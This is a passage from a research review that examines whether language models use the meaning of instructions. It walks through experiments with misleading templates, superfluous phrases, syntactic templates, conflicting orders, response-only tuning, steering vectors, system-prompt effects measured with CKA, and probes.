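All the wordings of the eight-word task asked for the same thing. Another way to test whether a model uses an instruction's meaning is to damage that meaning but keep something that looks like an instruction. If the model does equally well, it didn't need that meaning to do the task. But as with matched pairs, the rest of the prompt may have made the task clear.

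### Learning from the wrong instructions

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether models could tell if one sentence followed from another. They wrote more than 30 templates that put different text around the two sentences.

| Kind of template | Example of the added text |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
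| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | "If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong." |
| Null | No text |

They trained several models on small sets of correctly labelled examples, usually between 4 and 256, and measured how quickly accuracy rose under each template. The models included T5, which is not instruction-tuned, and T0, an instruction-tuned version of it. GPT-3 received 16 examples in its prompt instead of further training.

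Every model learned as fast with the irrelevant templates as with the instructive ones. Most learned much more slowly with no text between the sentences, so they did not simply ignore the templates. The misleading templates had no consistent effect. The 3-billion-parameter T0, for example, learned as fast with the moderately misleading templates as with the instructive ones, but more slowly with the extremely misleading ones.

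Labelled examples can teach a model the task whatever the instruction is, so the tests without examples are more relevant here. Only the T0 models scored well above chance in those tests. The 3-billion-parameter version did about as well with misleading templates as with instructive ones. T0++, a larger version trained on more datasets, did better on average with instructive templates than with any other kind. But it still got 78% right with the template "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with "Are we justified in saying". All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question correctly would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%.

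The answer words mattered more than the template. After 32 examples, the median accuracy of ALBERT, a small model, was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant that the second sentence followed from the first than when "no" did. T0 also learned faster from a misleading question answered with "yes" or "no" than from a sensible one answered with "cat" or "dog". This fits the view that models respond to the meaning of words, because "yes" is already associated with true statements and "cat" isn't.

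Webson and Pavlick concluded that there was little evidence that models use instructions as people do. They had assumed, without testing any people, that people would do badly with irrelevant or misleading instructions.

### What people do with the same prompts

Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, tested that assumption with paid online participants. Each participant answered one test question with "Yes" or "No", without examples or feedback, and then four control questions. For the misleading instructions, the researchers chose sentence pairs for which the stated task and the inference task had opposite answers. In one pair, the first sentence said that a female rabbit is called a doe, and the second said that it is called a buck. The sentences share many words, but the second doesn't follow from the first. If participants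 answered "Yes" when asked whether the sentences have similar words, they had therefore followed the instruction.

People usually ignored the irrelevant text and judged whether the second sentence followed. When the template was a complaint about Middle English inflections, they scored 79%, compared with 83% for T0++ and Flan-T5, 75% for GPT-4 and 67% for GPT-3.5. Good performance with an irrelevant instruction is not evidence that a model processes prompts differently from people. Two related sentences and a choice between "Yes" and "No" can suggest the task by themselves, as the request account would predict.

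People and most of the models responded differently to the misleading instructions. People tended to follow the instruction, even though this gave them a low score on the inference task. On the template for judging whether two sentences had the same meaning, people never gave the inference answer, while T0++ and GPT-4 always did, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 did 60% of the time. However, this template had only five test items. Across all ten misleading templates, GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern than the other models, but its results varied a lot between templates.

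Given the human data, the results on irrelevant templates no longer count as evidence against understanding, but the results on misleading templates still do. With misleading templates, the older models often did a different task from the one the user clearly asked for, which neither the form account nor the request account predicts. The researchers note that inference may be an unusually natural default for sentence pairs, so the results might differ with other tasks.

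### Task definitions reduced to a list of answers

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, changed the instructions during instruction tuning, whereas the researchers above changed the prompts of models that were already trained. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. In one task, the original definition was to answer "Yes" if a sentence explicitly answered a question, and "No" otherwise. They simplified this to "Label: Yes. Label: No." For tasks with free-text answers, they deleted the definition altogether.

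Models trained and tested with simplified definitions did almost as well as those with full ones. The simplified definitions left out both the command and its meaning, so neither seems to have been necessary. But each prompt also contained two worked examples, from which a model could infer the task. When the researchers gave these examples wrong answers during training, performance changed little with up to 50 training items per task. With 200 items, correct examples worked slightly better.

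Kung and Peng then compared the tuned model with random guessing among the permitted answers. On classification tasks, guessing scored 42.6%, and the model scored about 43% after training on very few items per task. The untuned model had scored 12.8%, mainly because only 27% of its replies were permitted answers. Training on one item per task raised that share to 97%, so much of the early gain from tuning came from learning to answer in the right format. Training on 200 items per task raised the score to 52%, about 10 points above guessing.

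Definitions mattered more for Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a much wider variety of instructions. Without training on these tasks, its classification accuracy fell only from 45.1% to 41.7% with simplified definitions, but its score on free-text tasks, which measures overlap with a reference answer, fell from 44.4 to 34.8. This difference makes sense if the model uses whatever information the prompt provides, because a list of labels reveals part of a classification task, and free-text tasks have no such list.

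### A harmless phrase that lowers the score

Adding words to a prompt can reveal a different weakness. In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) left the instruction intact and added a phrase that shouldn't change the answer, as in "Answer the following question without generating unrelated text." They replaced "unrelated" with synonyms and "text" with nouns common in FLAN, a large collection of instruction templates. They tested three models trained on FLAN.

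The table shows the results for the largest model, FLAN-UL2, which has 20 billion parameters. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and BBH contains varied, difficult reasoning tasks. Each row with an added phrase shows the average result over the synonyms for "unrelated".

| Noun in the added phrase | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| No added phrase | 53.1% | 34.5% |
| "answers" | 51.9% | 35.1% |
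| "summaries" | 49.4% | 16.7% |
| "text" | 48.8% | 20.9% |
| "words" | 31.1% | 19.8% |
| "questions" | 18.0% | 7.9% |

Replacing "answers" with "questions" lowered accuracy on MMLU by 34 points, although both versions have the same grammar and make the same request. Only the noun changed, so the word account explains this better than the other two. The phrase also names something the model should not produce, so the effect resembles the failed prohibitions in the previous section.

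However, the scores don't necessarily mean that the model knew less. Guessing among four options would give about 25% on MMLU, so a score of 18% suggests that many replies were not valid options. Suzuki and colleagues counted a reply as correct only if it matched the expected answer exactly, apart from capitals and spacing. The model might, for example, have written a question of its own or added an explanation.

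They attribute the drops to the models overfitting to the wording of the training templates. The results only partly support this. By their measure, "answers" is more characteristic of FLAN's templates than "sentences", but "sentences" lowered the MMLU score by 21.5 points and "answers" by only 1.2. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, was also much less affected, losing 1.3 points on average when they changed the noun.

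### The same grammatical pattern with different words

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, kept the grammatical pattern of a sentence and replaced its words. They define a syntactic template as a frequent sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?", for example, has the pattern adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. A model could learn to associate such a pattern with a subject area, or domain, if the pattern is much more common there than elsewhere. For a template *t* and a domain *d*, this means that

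$$P(t\mid d)\gg P(t)$$

The model might then respond to the pattern even when the words mean something else. In the paper's opening example, a model answered "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" with "France".

To test this under controlled conditions, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of three sizes on 21,606 statements linking pairs of names or terms, such as Paris and France. The pairs belonged to 17 relations, such as country, place of birth and genre, and each relation had its own syntactic template. The models had to supply the second item. They were then tested on five wordings: the original from training, one with synonyms, one with antonyms, one with random words of the same parts of speech, and a paraphrase with a different grammatical pattern.

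They also tested each pair with templates from other domains, such as using the wording for a film's genre to ask about a city's country. The table gives the accuracy of the tuned model with 13 billion parameters. The examples use the template for countries.

| Wording | Example | Own template | Template from another domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.94 | 0.40 |
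| Synonyms | "Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | "Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | "Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | "One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and" | 0.84 | 0.50 |

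The equal scores for synonyms and antonyms suggest that meaning had little effect on the model. But the antonyms in this example don't reverse the meaning, because to "lack a superficial detachment" is roughly to be connected. Other antonym templates in the study do reverse it, including one in which one thing "rarely connects to" another. A separate score for those templates would be more informative.

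Accuracy fell to 0.13 with random words, and the smaller tuned models scored 0.24 and 0.22. If the grammatical pattern were enough to produce the answer, accuracy should have stayed high, so the opening example, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", was not typical of the controlled experiment. The pattern seemed to help only when the sentence remained fluent.

A model may also answer from memorised word pairs. If it has often seen "Paris" near "France", it may answer "France" whatever the surrounding words are, which would be lexical priming and not a response to syntax. Memorised pairs alone can't explain the table, because they would produce high scores with every wording and template. They could still explain some of the correct answers after random words, and part of the 0.40 that remained when the template came from another domain.

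The drop from 0.94 to 0.40 is strong evidence that the model had learned to connect each template with a relation. It is less clear that this was a mistake, because the researchers deliberately worded all the templates as vague associations. The template was therefore often the only clue to which relation they meant. In one test, the model had to complete a sentence saying that the United Kingdom has "a fundamental association with" something. The expected answer was "London", and the model wrote "England", which also makes sense. The model might have relied less on the pattern if the instruction had clearly stated the relation.

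Instruction tuning made little difference. The 13-billion-parameter base model, fine-tuned on the same statements, fell from 0.94 to 0.37 with the exact wording and scored 0.07 with random words. The experiment concerns form in a broad sense, the order of parts of speech, and shows that a model can learn to use that order as a cue when the training data make it informative. It doesn't compare commands with other grammatical moods, because the templates are all statements.

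### Syntactic patterns in released models

Shaib and colleagues also looked for this effect in models they had not trained. They took tasks from FlanV2, a later version of the FLAN collection, and rewrote the instructions in the same ways. The table shows accuracy on Sentiment140, in which the model labels short messages as positive, negative or neutral. Templates are "familiar" if the model had answered correctly when they were used in their original wording, and "other" if it had not.

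| Model | Synonyms, familiar | Synonyms, other | Antonyms, familiar | Antonyms, other | Random words, familiar | Random words, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

An antonym version might read "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" The researchers still counted the original label as correct, so a high score meant the model had ignored the "not". GPT-4o mini ignored it when given a message about craving a computer game, answering that the message's attitude was positive.

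The gaps between familiar and other templates are weaker evidence. The researchers sorted the templates by whether the model had succeeded with them, so the familiar group would probably do better after a small rewording even if syntax had no special effect. The samples also seem small, because GPT-4o mini's four scores on familiar templates, including 0.88 for paraphrases, are all close to multiples of one eighth. Of these models, only OLMo 2 is known to have been trained on the datasets, and the researchers describe the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative. A separate case study suggests that syntactic patterns can also affect whether a model refuses a request.

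On another dataset, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 4 scored almost the same with both groups of templates. Shaib and colleagues interpret this as memorisation. Llama may instead have inferred the task from the sentences, as people did with irrelevant instructions.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports related errors in newer models. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The researchers used an automated search for such failures, so their examples don't show how common these are in ordinary use.

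Researchers traced some errors in Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to their cause. The data contained about 250 questions with a false premise, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", paired with replies that rejected the premise. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. These false denials became less frequent when the researchers trained models with fewer such examples or added similar questions with true premises. The question's pattern had triggered the denials regardless of the facts, although that pattern included the content word "invent" as well as grammar.

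A single unusual word could have a similar effect. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, 85% of them in one set of programming tasks. The model sometimes wrote code in response to formally worded requests unrelated to programming. In another test, the researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of the model's data-extraction tasks. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B's results hardly changed. In these cases, the training data had linked a word or style to one kind of task, and that link affected the response more than what the prompt asked for.

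### Instructions that conflict with the obvious task

Unlike a misleading template, an explicit order to give a wrong answer leaves no doubt about what the user wants. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave five tuned Qwen3.5 models ordinary tasks with either a normal instruction or a conflicting one. The conflicting instructions were to choose an incorrect option, report the opposite sentiment or return twice the answer to a mathematics problem.

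A model that can't solve a problem may appear to obey an order to get it wrong. The researchers therefore counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the normal instruction. Their failure rate is

$$F=\frac{\text{questions with the original correct answer under both instructions}}{\text{questions answered correctly under the normal instruction}}$$

The table shows results for science questions (ARC-Challenge), film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) and arithmetic problems (MultiArith), averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

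| Model size | Science, normal accuracy | Science, failure rate | Reviews, failure rate | Arithmetic, failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 65.0% | 79.8% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2B | 80.3% | 92.1% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4B | 91.7% | 36.1% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9B | 94.5% | 20.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27B | 97.5% | 0.5% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The smallest models usually answered the science questions correctly even when told not to. The largest almost always obeyed, though it did worse than the 9-billion-parameter model on arithmetic. Both instructions were commands, so responding to command form alone cannot explain the large models' success, which required using the difference in meaning between "correctly" and "incorrectly". The smallest models' good scores with the normal instruction are weak evidence that they were following it, because they gave mostly the same answers when told to do the opposite.

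The wording of the conflicting instruction mattered most for mid-sized models. On the science questions, the 4-billion-parameter model's failure rate had a standard deviation of 28 points across the three wordings. One wording told the model to answer incorrectly, and another told it to find the correct option and then select a different one.

The method may also have made the instruction harder to follow. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, and for multiple-choice questions they took whichever of the four letters was the most probable next token. A model therefore had to find the right answer and reject it in a single step. Some failures may reflect the difficulty of doing both at once rather than a failure to recognise the instruction.

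*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. In one task, a model had to answer a list of easy questions and get a certain number wrong on purpose. In English, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering scored 58%, and the version that doesn't scored 22%. In Chinese, they scored 95% and 20%. Reasoning was not always enough, since GPT-OSS-120B, which also reasons, scored 33% in English, far below o3-mini's 94%.

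Sometimes a model would serve the user better by not following the instruction. Another task in *Inverse IFEval* asked how many televisions a factory could assemble in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the four options ran from 1,516 to 1,519. A good reply would point out that none of them is correct. On this task, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 6% in English, compared with 35% for the non-reasoning version and 60% for GPT-5. A model can therefore get better at following unusual instructions without getting better at noticing when an ordinary one makes no sense.

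### Leaving the instruction out

As described in the section on orders, questions and statements, a tuned model classified IMDB film reviews just as well without an instruction. Lim and Lim (2026), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, ran the same kind of test with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They instructed the model to pick the correct option and respond with only its label, and they labelled the same options with numbers, letters or Roman numerals.

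| Option labels | Accuracy with the instruction, 20 models | Change without it, 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 63.1% | −1.9 points |
| A, B, C, D | 42.2% | −5.7 points |
| I, II, III, IV | 32.6% | −10.8 points |

When the options were numbered, the models did almost as well without an instruction. A question followed by four possible answers makes the task clear, so these models didn't need a command to start answering. With other labels, the effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. When the options had letters, removing the instruction lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 32.5 points but raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's by 14.6.

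Many of these changes probably concern the format of the reply, because Lim and Lim accepted only the exact label, and without the instruction the prompt did not rule out an explanation. Replies often missed the format even with the instruction. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions, 99% of replies were permitted labels when the options had numbers, but only 51% were when the options had letters. Many of the rest used a number despite the instruction to use a letter.

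The researchers also kept the instruction but deleted the text of the options, leaving only the question and four empty labels. Picking a label at random would give 25% accuracy. Average accuracy was 23% with numbers, 14% with letters and 13% with Roman numerals. Lim and Lim count the low scores as failures to follow a simple instruction. But their scoring does not distinguish a reply that points out the missing options from one that uses the wrong kind of label, and many users would prefer the first of these to a random guess.

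## What training and internal measurements show

Researchers can leave instructions out of training, just as Lim and Lim left the instruction out of the prompt. If instruction tuning teaches a model to link the command form with compliance, a model tuned without commands should not learn that link.

### Training on responses alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt and colleagues trained two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on LIMA, a set of 1,030 instructions with responses. They trained one version of each model with standard instruction tuning and another on the responses alone, leaving the user's turn empty.

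This training can teach a model what good responses look like, but not which response belongs to which instruction. In a blog post of the same name, Hewitt wrote that he had expected the training to produce a nonsense model.

The researchers then gave the models ordinary instructions and had another language model compare each reply with one from the normally tuned version. A win rate of 50% would mean the two models were equally good. The researchers repeated the test with models trained on a single narrow task.

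| Training data | User's turn during training | Llama-2-7B, win rate | OLMo-7B, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses | Empty | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics | A word problem | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | "Write a poem called …" | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python code | A short request for code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | "Recipe for …" | 14.6% | 21.5% |
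| Chess games | The players' ratings | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models tuned on responses alone, without user commands, did almost as well as the normally tuned ones. Slightly less than 10% of the responses repeat the instruction, which could have taught the models to connect instructions with responses. But OLMo still won 43.3% of comparisons after the researchers removed most of the repetition.

The single-task results also suggest that models can learn to follow instructions from tuning data without commands. The mathematics problems usually end in a question, and the recipe titles have no verb, yet training on either produced fairly general instruction following. The models trained on mathematics did at least as well as those trained on poems, where every prompt was an order. The chess models, however, almost always wrote chess games, whatever the user asked for. The datasets differ in many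 ways besides grammatical mood, so this isn't a controlled test of its effect.

Hewitt and colleagues got some instruction following without any training by adjusting Llama's probabilities with three rules. The rules gradually raised the probability that the reply would end, changed the probabilities of 15 words such as "I" and "should," and penalised words already used in the reply. None of the rules depends on the instruction's content, but the adjusted model won 24.4% of its comparisons, so the connection between instructions and suitable replies must have come from the base model.

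The researchers tested for this connection by checking whether a model gave a higher probability to an instruction's own response than to a response to another instruction. The base Llama model did so for 80.4% of pairs and the tuned one for 77.4%. But word associations could produce much of this result. For example, a response to a request for a tiramisu recipe is more likely to mention tiramisu than a response to an unrelated instruction.

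The experiment is good evidence that tuning doesn't have to create a link from command form to compliance. Such a link could still exist, because a model could learn it in pretraining, for instance from web forums where people make requests and others respond. Some developers also add instruction data to the pretraining text. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama 2, but OLMo's developers had not intentionally included any, and OLMo's results were similar.

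The chat template may have helped too. The marker for the assistant's turn came before every response in training and after the instruction in the test. The model could have learned to write a helpful response after this marker without learning anything about commands. Replacing the role names in the markers with "A" and "B" hardly changed Llama's win rate (41.8%), so the word "assistant" was not essential, but the neutral markers still divided the text into two turns.

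### The words that tuned models rely on

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, made an early attempt to find out what tuning changes inside a model. They compared LLaMA with Vicuna, a tuned version of it, and Mistral 7B with its tuned version. They defined the importance of a word in the prompt as the amount by which removing it would lower the probability of a word in the response:

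$$I_{n,m}=p(y_m\mid Z_m)-p(y_m\mid Z_m\text{ without }x_n)$$

Here *xₙ* is a word in the prompt, *yₘ* is a word in the response, and *Zₘ* is all the text before *yₘ*. They used the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive its output is to small changes in the input, to estimate the effect of deleting each prompt word without deleting the words one by one. They then scored each prompt word higher if it influenced many words of the response.

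The researchers marked the instruction in each prompt by hand and judged whether Vicuna had followed it. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts, the instruction's words scored 1.46 on average when Vicuna followed the instruction and 0.93 when it didn't. Vicuna's scores were higher than LLaMA's. The words of an instruction therefore seem to influence the whole response when a model follows it. But the marked passages included background information as well as the command, so the scores don't show whether the command form contributed.

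Wu and colleagues also used each attention head's weights, rather than its attention on actual prompts, to work out which pairs of related words it would tend to connect. They did this for 45 instruction verbs, such as "write," "create" and "classify," and for 3,000 common verbs. For each verb, they took the heads whose number of pairs had changed with tuning and calculated the percentage that had gained pairs. A figure of 50% would mean that as many heads gained pairs as lost them.

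In the first eight of LLaMA's 32 layers, the average was 66% for instruction verbs and 50% for common verbs. In the same layers of Mistral, it was 69% and 53%. The differences in later layers were not statistically significant. This pattern fits a word-based explanation, in which tuning adds new associations to verbs like "write." It gives little evidence about the effect of grammatical mood, since the same verb appears in "Write an essay" and "I have to write an essay."

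*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) compared models' attention on sentences with and without an instruction attached. In LLaMA, the instruction's effect on attention weakened in the deeper layers. In the tuned models Vicuna and Alpaca, it grew stronger. Putting meaningless text in front of the sentence did not have this effect, so the tuned models were not simply reacting to extra words. But an instruction differs from meaningless text in both grammar and meaning, so a statement with the same vocabulary would have been a better control.

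Instruction tuning may mostly adjust parts the base model already has. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three small base models with their tuned versions on prompts that contradicted what the models had learned in training. The attention heads involved in resolving the conflict overlapped by 60% to 82% between the base and tuned versions, and tuning had changed how strongly those heads acted. The tuned models were also much more likely to reject a brief false statement in the prompt.

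### Adding an instruction without writing it

An instruction can affect a model even if it isn't in the prompt. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, did this by changing the model's activations directly:

1. They gave the model a request such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" and recorded its activations at the last token.
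2. They recorded the activations again after adding an instruction, such as "ensuring the output is valid JSON."
3. They subtracted the first set of activations from the second and averaged the differences over many requests.
4. They scaled the result, called a steering vector, and added it to the activations in one layer while the model answered a new request.

If **x**ᵢ and **x**ᵢ⁺ are the activations for request *i* without and with the instruction, the average difference over *N* requests is

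$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\mathbf{x}_i^{+}-\mathbf{x}_i)$$

They tested this on four tuned models with instructions about the format or language of the reply. Without a written instruction or steering, about 10% of replies met the requirement by accident, for instance because they contained no commas. Steering alone raised this to about 30%. A written instruction alone raised it to between 60% and 90%, and adding steering to the instruction noticeably improved results in two of the four models.

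A steering result shows that adding a vector is enough to change the output, but not that the model normally follows written instructions in the same way or that the vector represents only the instruction. Stolfo and colleagues checked which tokens the vectors made most probable.

| Instruction | Tokens that the vector promotes |
|---|---|
| Reply in JSON | "json," "JSON," opening brackets |
| Use lowercase | "lower," "lowest," "russ" |
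| Reply in German | "die," "im," "dies" |
| Reply in Hindi | "Indian," "raj," "India" |
| Reply in Urdu | "Islam," "Pakistan," "Pak" |

The German vector promotes words that a German reply would contain. The Urdu vector promotes names associated with the language, such as Pakistan, which a reply in Urdu about Lionel Messi would not need. The Urdu vector seems to combine the instruction with associations of the word "Urdu," similar to semantic leakage in ordinary text. Subtracting the activations for a sentence such as "My neighbour speaks Urdu" would remove more of these associations.

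The method is also poorly suited to finding a general signal for commands. Both versions of the Messi prompt begin with the command "List some facts," so any signal that marks the prompt as a command would mostly cancel out in the subtraction, leaving information about the particular requirement.

### One task in several forms

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, came closer to comparing grammatical forms. They looked for attention heads whose output, translated directly into tokens, names the task. For example, when Llama 3.1 8B Instruct processed "The antonym of push is," some heads produced the word "opposite."

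The prompts for the antonym task included an order ("Give me the antonym of the following word"), a question ("What word is the opposite of the word in the question?") and an unfinished statement ("The antonym of push is"). Other prompts contained only examples, such as a list of countries with their capitals. On average, 73% of the heads that named a task were the same for instructions and examples, so the model didn't need a command to activate most of them.

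The researchers then tested whether these heads affected the answer. They gave the model a prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't specify a task, and replaced the heads' output with their average output from prompts about capital cities, a technique called activation patching. Outputs from different wordings of the same task had similar effects, restoring 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Outputs from prompts about currencies did not have the same effect on the capital-city task.

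This is hard to reconcile with the view that models respond only to a prompt's form, because the internal signal for a task seems to work much the same way whether the prompt is an order, a question or a statement. However, Yang and colleagues did not design the experiment to compare grammatical moods, and its prompts also differ in vocabulary. Accuracy on antonyms varied by up to a factor of four between prompts, and prompts that led to correct answers activated the heads more strongly. Sorting the prompts by mood would show whether orders tend to produce a stronger signal.

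The same kind of internal signal can make a model follow an instruction or merely repeat a word, depending on the signal's strength. When researchers moderately strengthened the attention heads associated with Python, a model that had been writing JavaScript switched to Python 90% of the time. When they strengthened the heads too much, the model just repeated "Python Python."

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found much less overlap between the heads used for instructions and those used for examples. Of the 20 most important heads for each, only 7 were the same in the Llama 3.2 3B models and 4 in the Llama 3.1 models. The study selected heads by their effect on performance, not by whether their output named the task. A model may represent a task in several ways, some of which depend on how the prompt conveys it. But an instruction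 differs from a list of examples in much more than grammatical mood, so the separate heads are not necessarily detecting commands.

### Before the model reads the question

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) examined when a model forms its representation of an instruction. They tested base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 using pairs of instructions that could apply to the same word, such as stating whether an animal can fly and stating its typical colour.

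They recorded the activations at the last token of the instruction, before the model had read the animal's name, and inserted those activations into a run whose prompt contained only a filler token and the name. This moved the right answer up the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so the activations must already have contained information about the task. The base models formed such representations too, but Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that tuning was necessary for them to determine how the model processed the question. This would help explain why a base model can represent a task without carrying it out.

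When the researchers reworded each instruction in 200 ways, the model's activations still clustered by task. This shows that the model distinguishes tasks despite changes in wording, but it doesn't show that the model distinguishes instructions from other sentences.

The study also found a problem with testing one part of a model at a time. Inserting activations into two layers together often helped more than the two separate effects combined. If *f* measures the improvement and *a* and *b* are the activations for the two layers, then

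$$f(a\text{ and }b)\geq f(a)+f(b)$$

In ablation, researchers switch off part of a model to see what changes. If the output changes, the model was relying on that part in that setting. If it doesn't, the part may still matter in combination with others, or another part may have taken over its role. The small effect of switching off ten heads in the tuned models that Ren and Wang studied therefore does not prove that those heads do nothing. Mann and colleagues switched off heads one at a time to find those behind rebound, so they could have missed some for the same reason.

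### System prompts inside 17 models

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how much a system prompt changes a model's processing of the user's message. They wrote 20 system prompts, four in each of five categories, and combined them with 100 general questions and tasks. They tested 17 tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

For each layer, they compared the activations with and without the system prompt, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA):

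$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

*X* and *Y* are tables of activations, with one row per token and each column adjusted to average zero. ‖·‖ with the subscript *F* is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means the tokens relate to one another in the same way in both tables, and 0 means the tables have nothing in common. The researchers counted a layer as changed if its average score fell below 0.95. The table gives the average scores for the 14 smaller models.

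| Kind of system prompt | Layers changed |
|---|---|
| Persona, such as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Format of the reply | 44.5% |
| Subject area | 26.2% |
| Safety | 7.3% |
| Minimal | 4.9% |

How much the reply has to change explains the ranking better than prompt length does. Among the personas, the Shakespearean actor prompt changed 61.2% of layers and the kindergarten teacher prompt only 36.2%, presumably because a chatbot's usual style is closer to a teacher's. Length doesn't fit the ranking, because the safety prompts were slightly longer than the persona prompts.

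Usama and Chang conclude from tests on general questions that models register safety prompts without deeply acting on them. Dangerous requests would have been a better test. Most general questions give a model no reason to refuse, so a safety prompt should have little effect on how the model processes them.

They also found that safety prompts and the opposite statement, "You have no restrictions," changed almost the same layers by almost the same amounts. They take this as evidence that the two kinds of prompt use the same internal pathways. However, each CKA score measures the size of a change from the baseline, not its direction, so two prompts with opposite effects could have the same scores.

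To check that the changed layers affected the output, the researchers replaced the activations in the five most changed layers with those from a run without a system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this altered the amount of code in replies to programming questions more than replacing the five least changed layers did. This is unsurprising, since the activations in the least changed layers were replaced with nearly identical ones, which can't have much effect.

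### Probes for instructions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations. According to *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), probes test what information is present in those activations. A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probe may also have learned to detect something else that usually accompanies the property. For example, a probe for commands may detect the word "write" if most of the commands in its training data contain it.

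Usama and Chang trained a probe to identify which of five categories a system prompt belonged to. Its average accuracy was 97.8%, compared with 21% for guessing. But their data contained 100 examples of each of only 19 system prompts. If the same prompts appeared in both the training and test data, the probe could have learned to recognise those 19 prompts rather than the categories. Testing it on system prompts it wasn't trained on would rule this out.

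Other studies try to distinguish instructions from the text they apply to, such as an email that the model has to summarise. *ASIDE* (2025) trained probes to classify individual tokens as one or the other. In ordinary models, the probes became reliable only after several layers, once the activations contained information from the surrounding text, so the identity of each token was not enough. The surrounding text could have revealed the difference through grammar, but also through position or subject matter.

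*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) measured the distance between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's activations for instructions and for users' text. The two sets of activations were partly separate in the middle layers, but not in the later layers that determine the output. The instructions and users' text came from different collections, 300 texts from each, so some of the separation may reflect differences in topic or style.

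None of these probes separates whether a text is a request from which words it uses, because the words change along with the kind of text. Lindsey's aquarium prompts come closer, since some differed by little more than a pronoun, but he measured how strongly the model represented aquariums, not whether it represented the sentence as a request.
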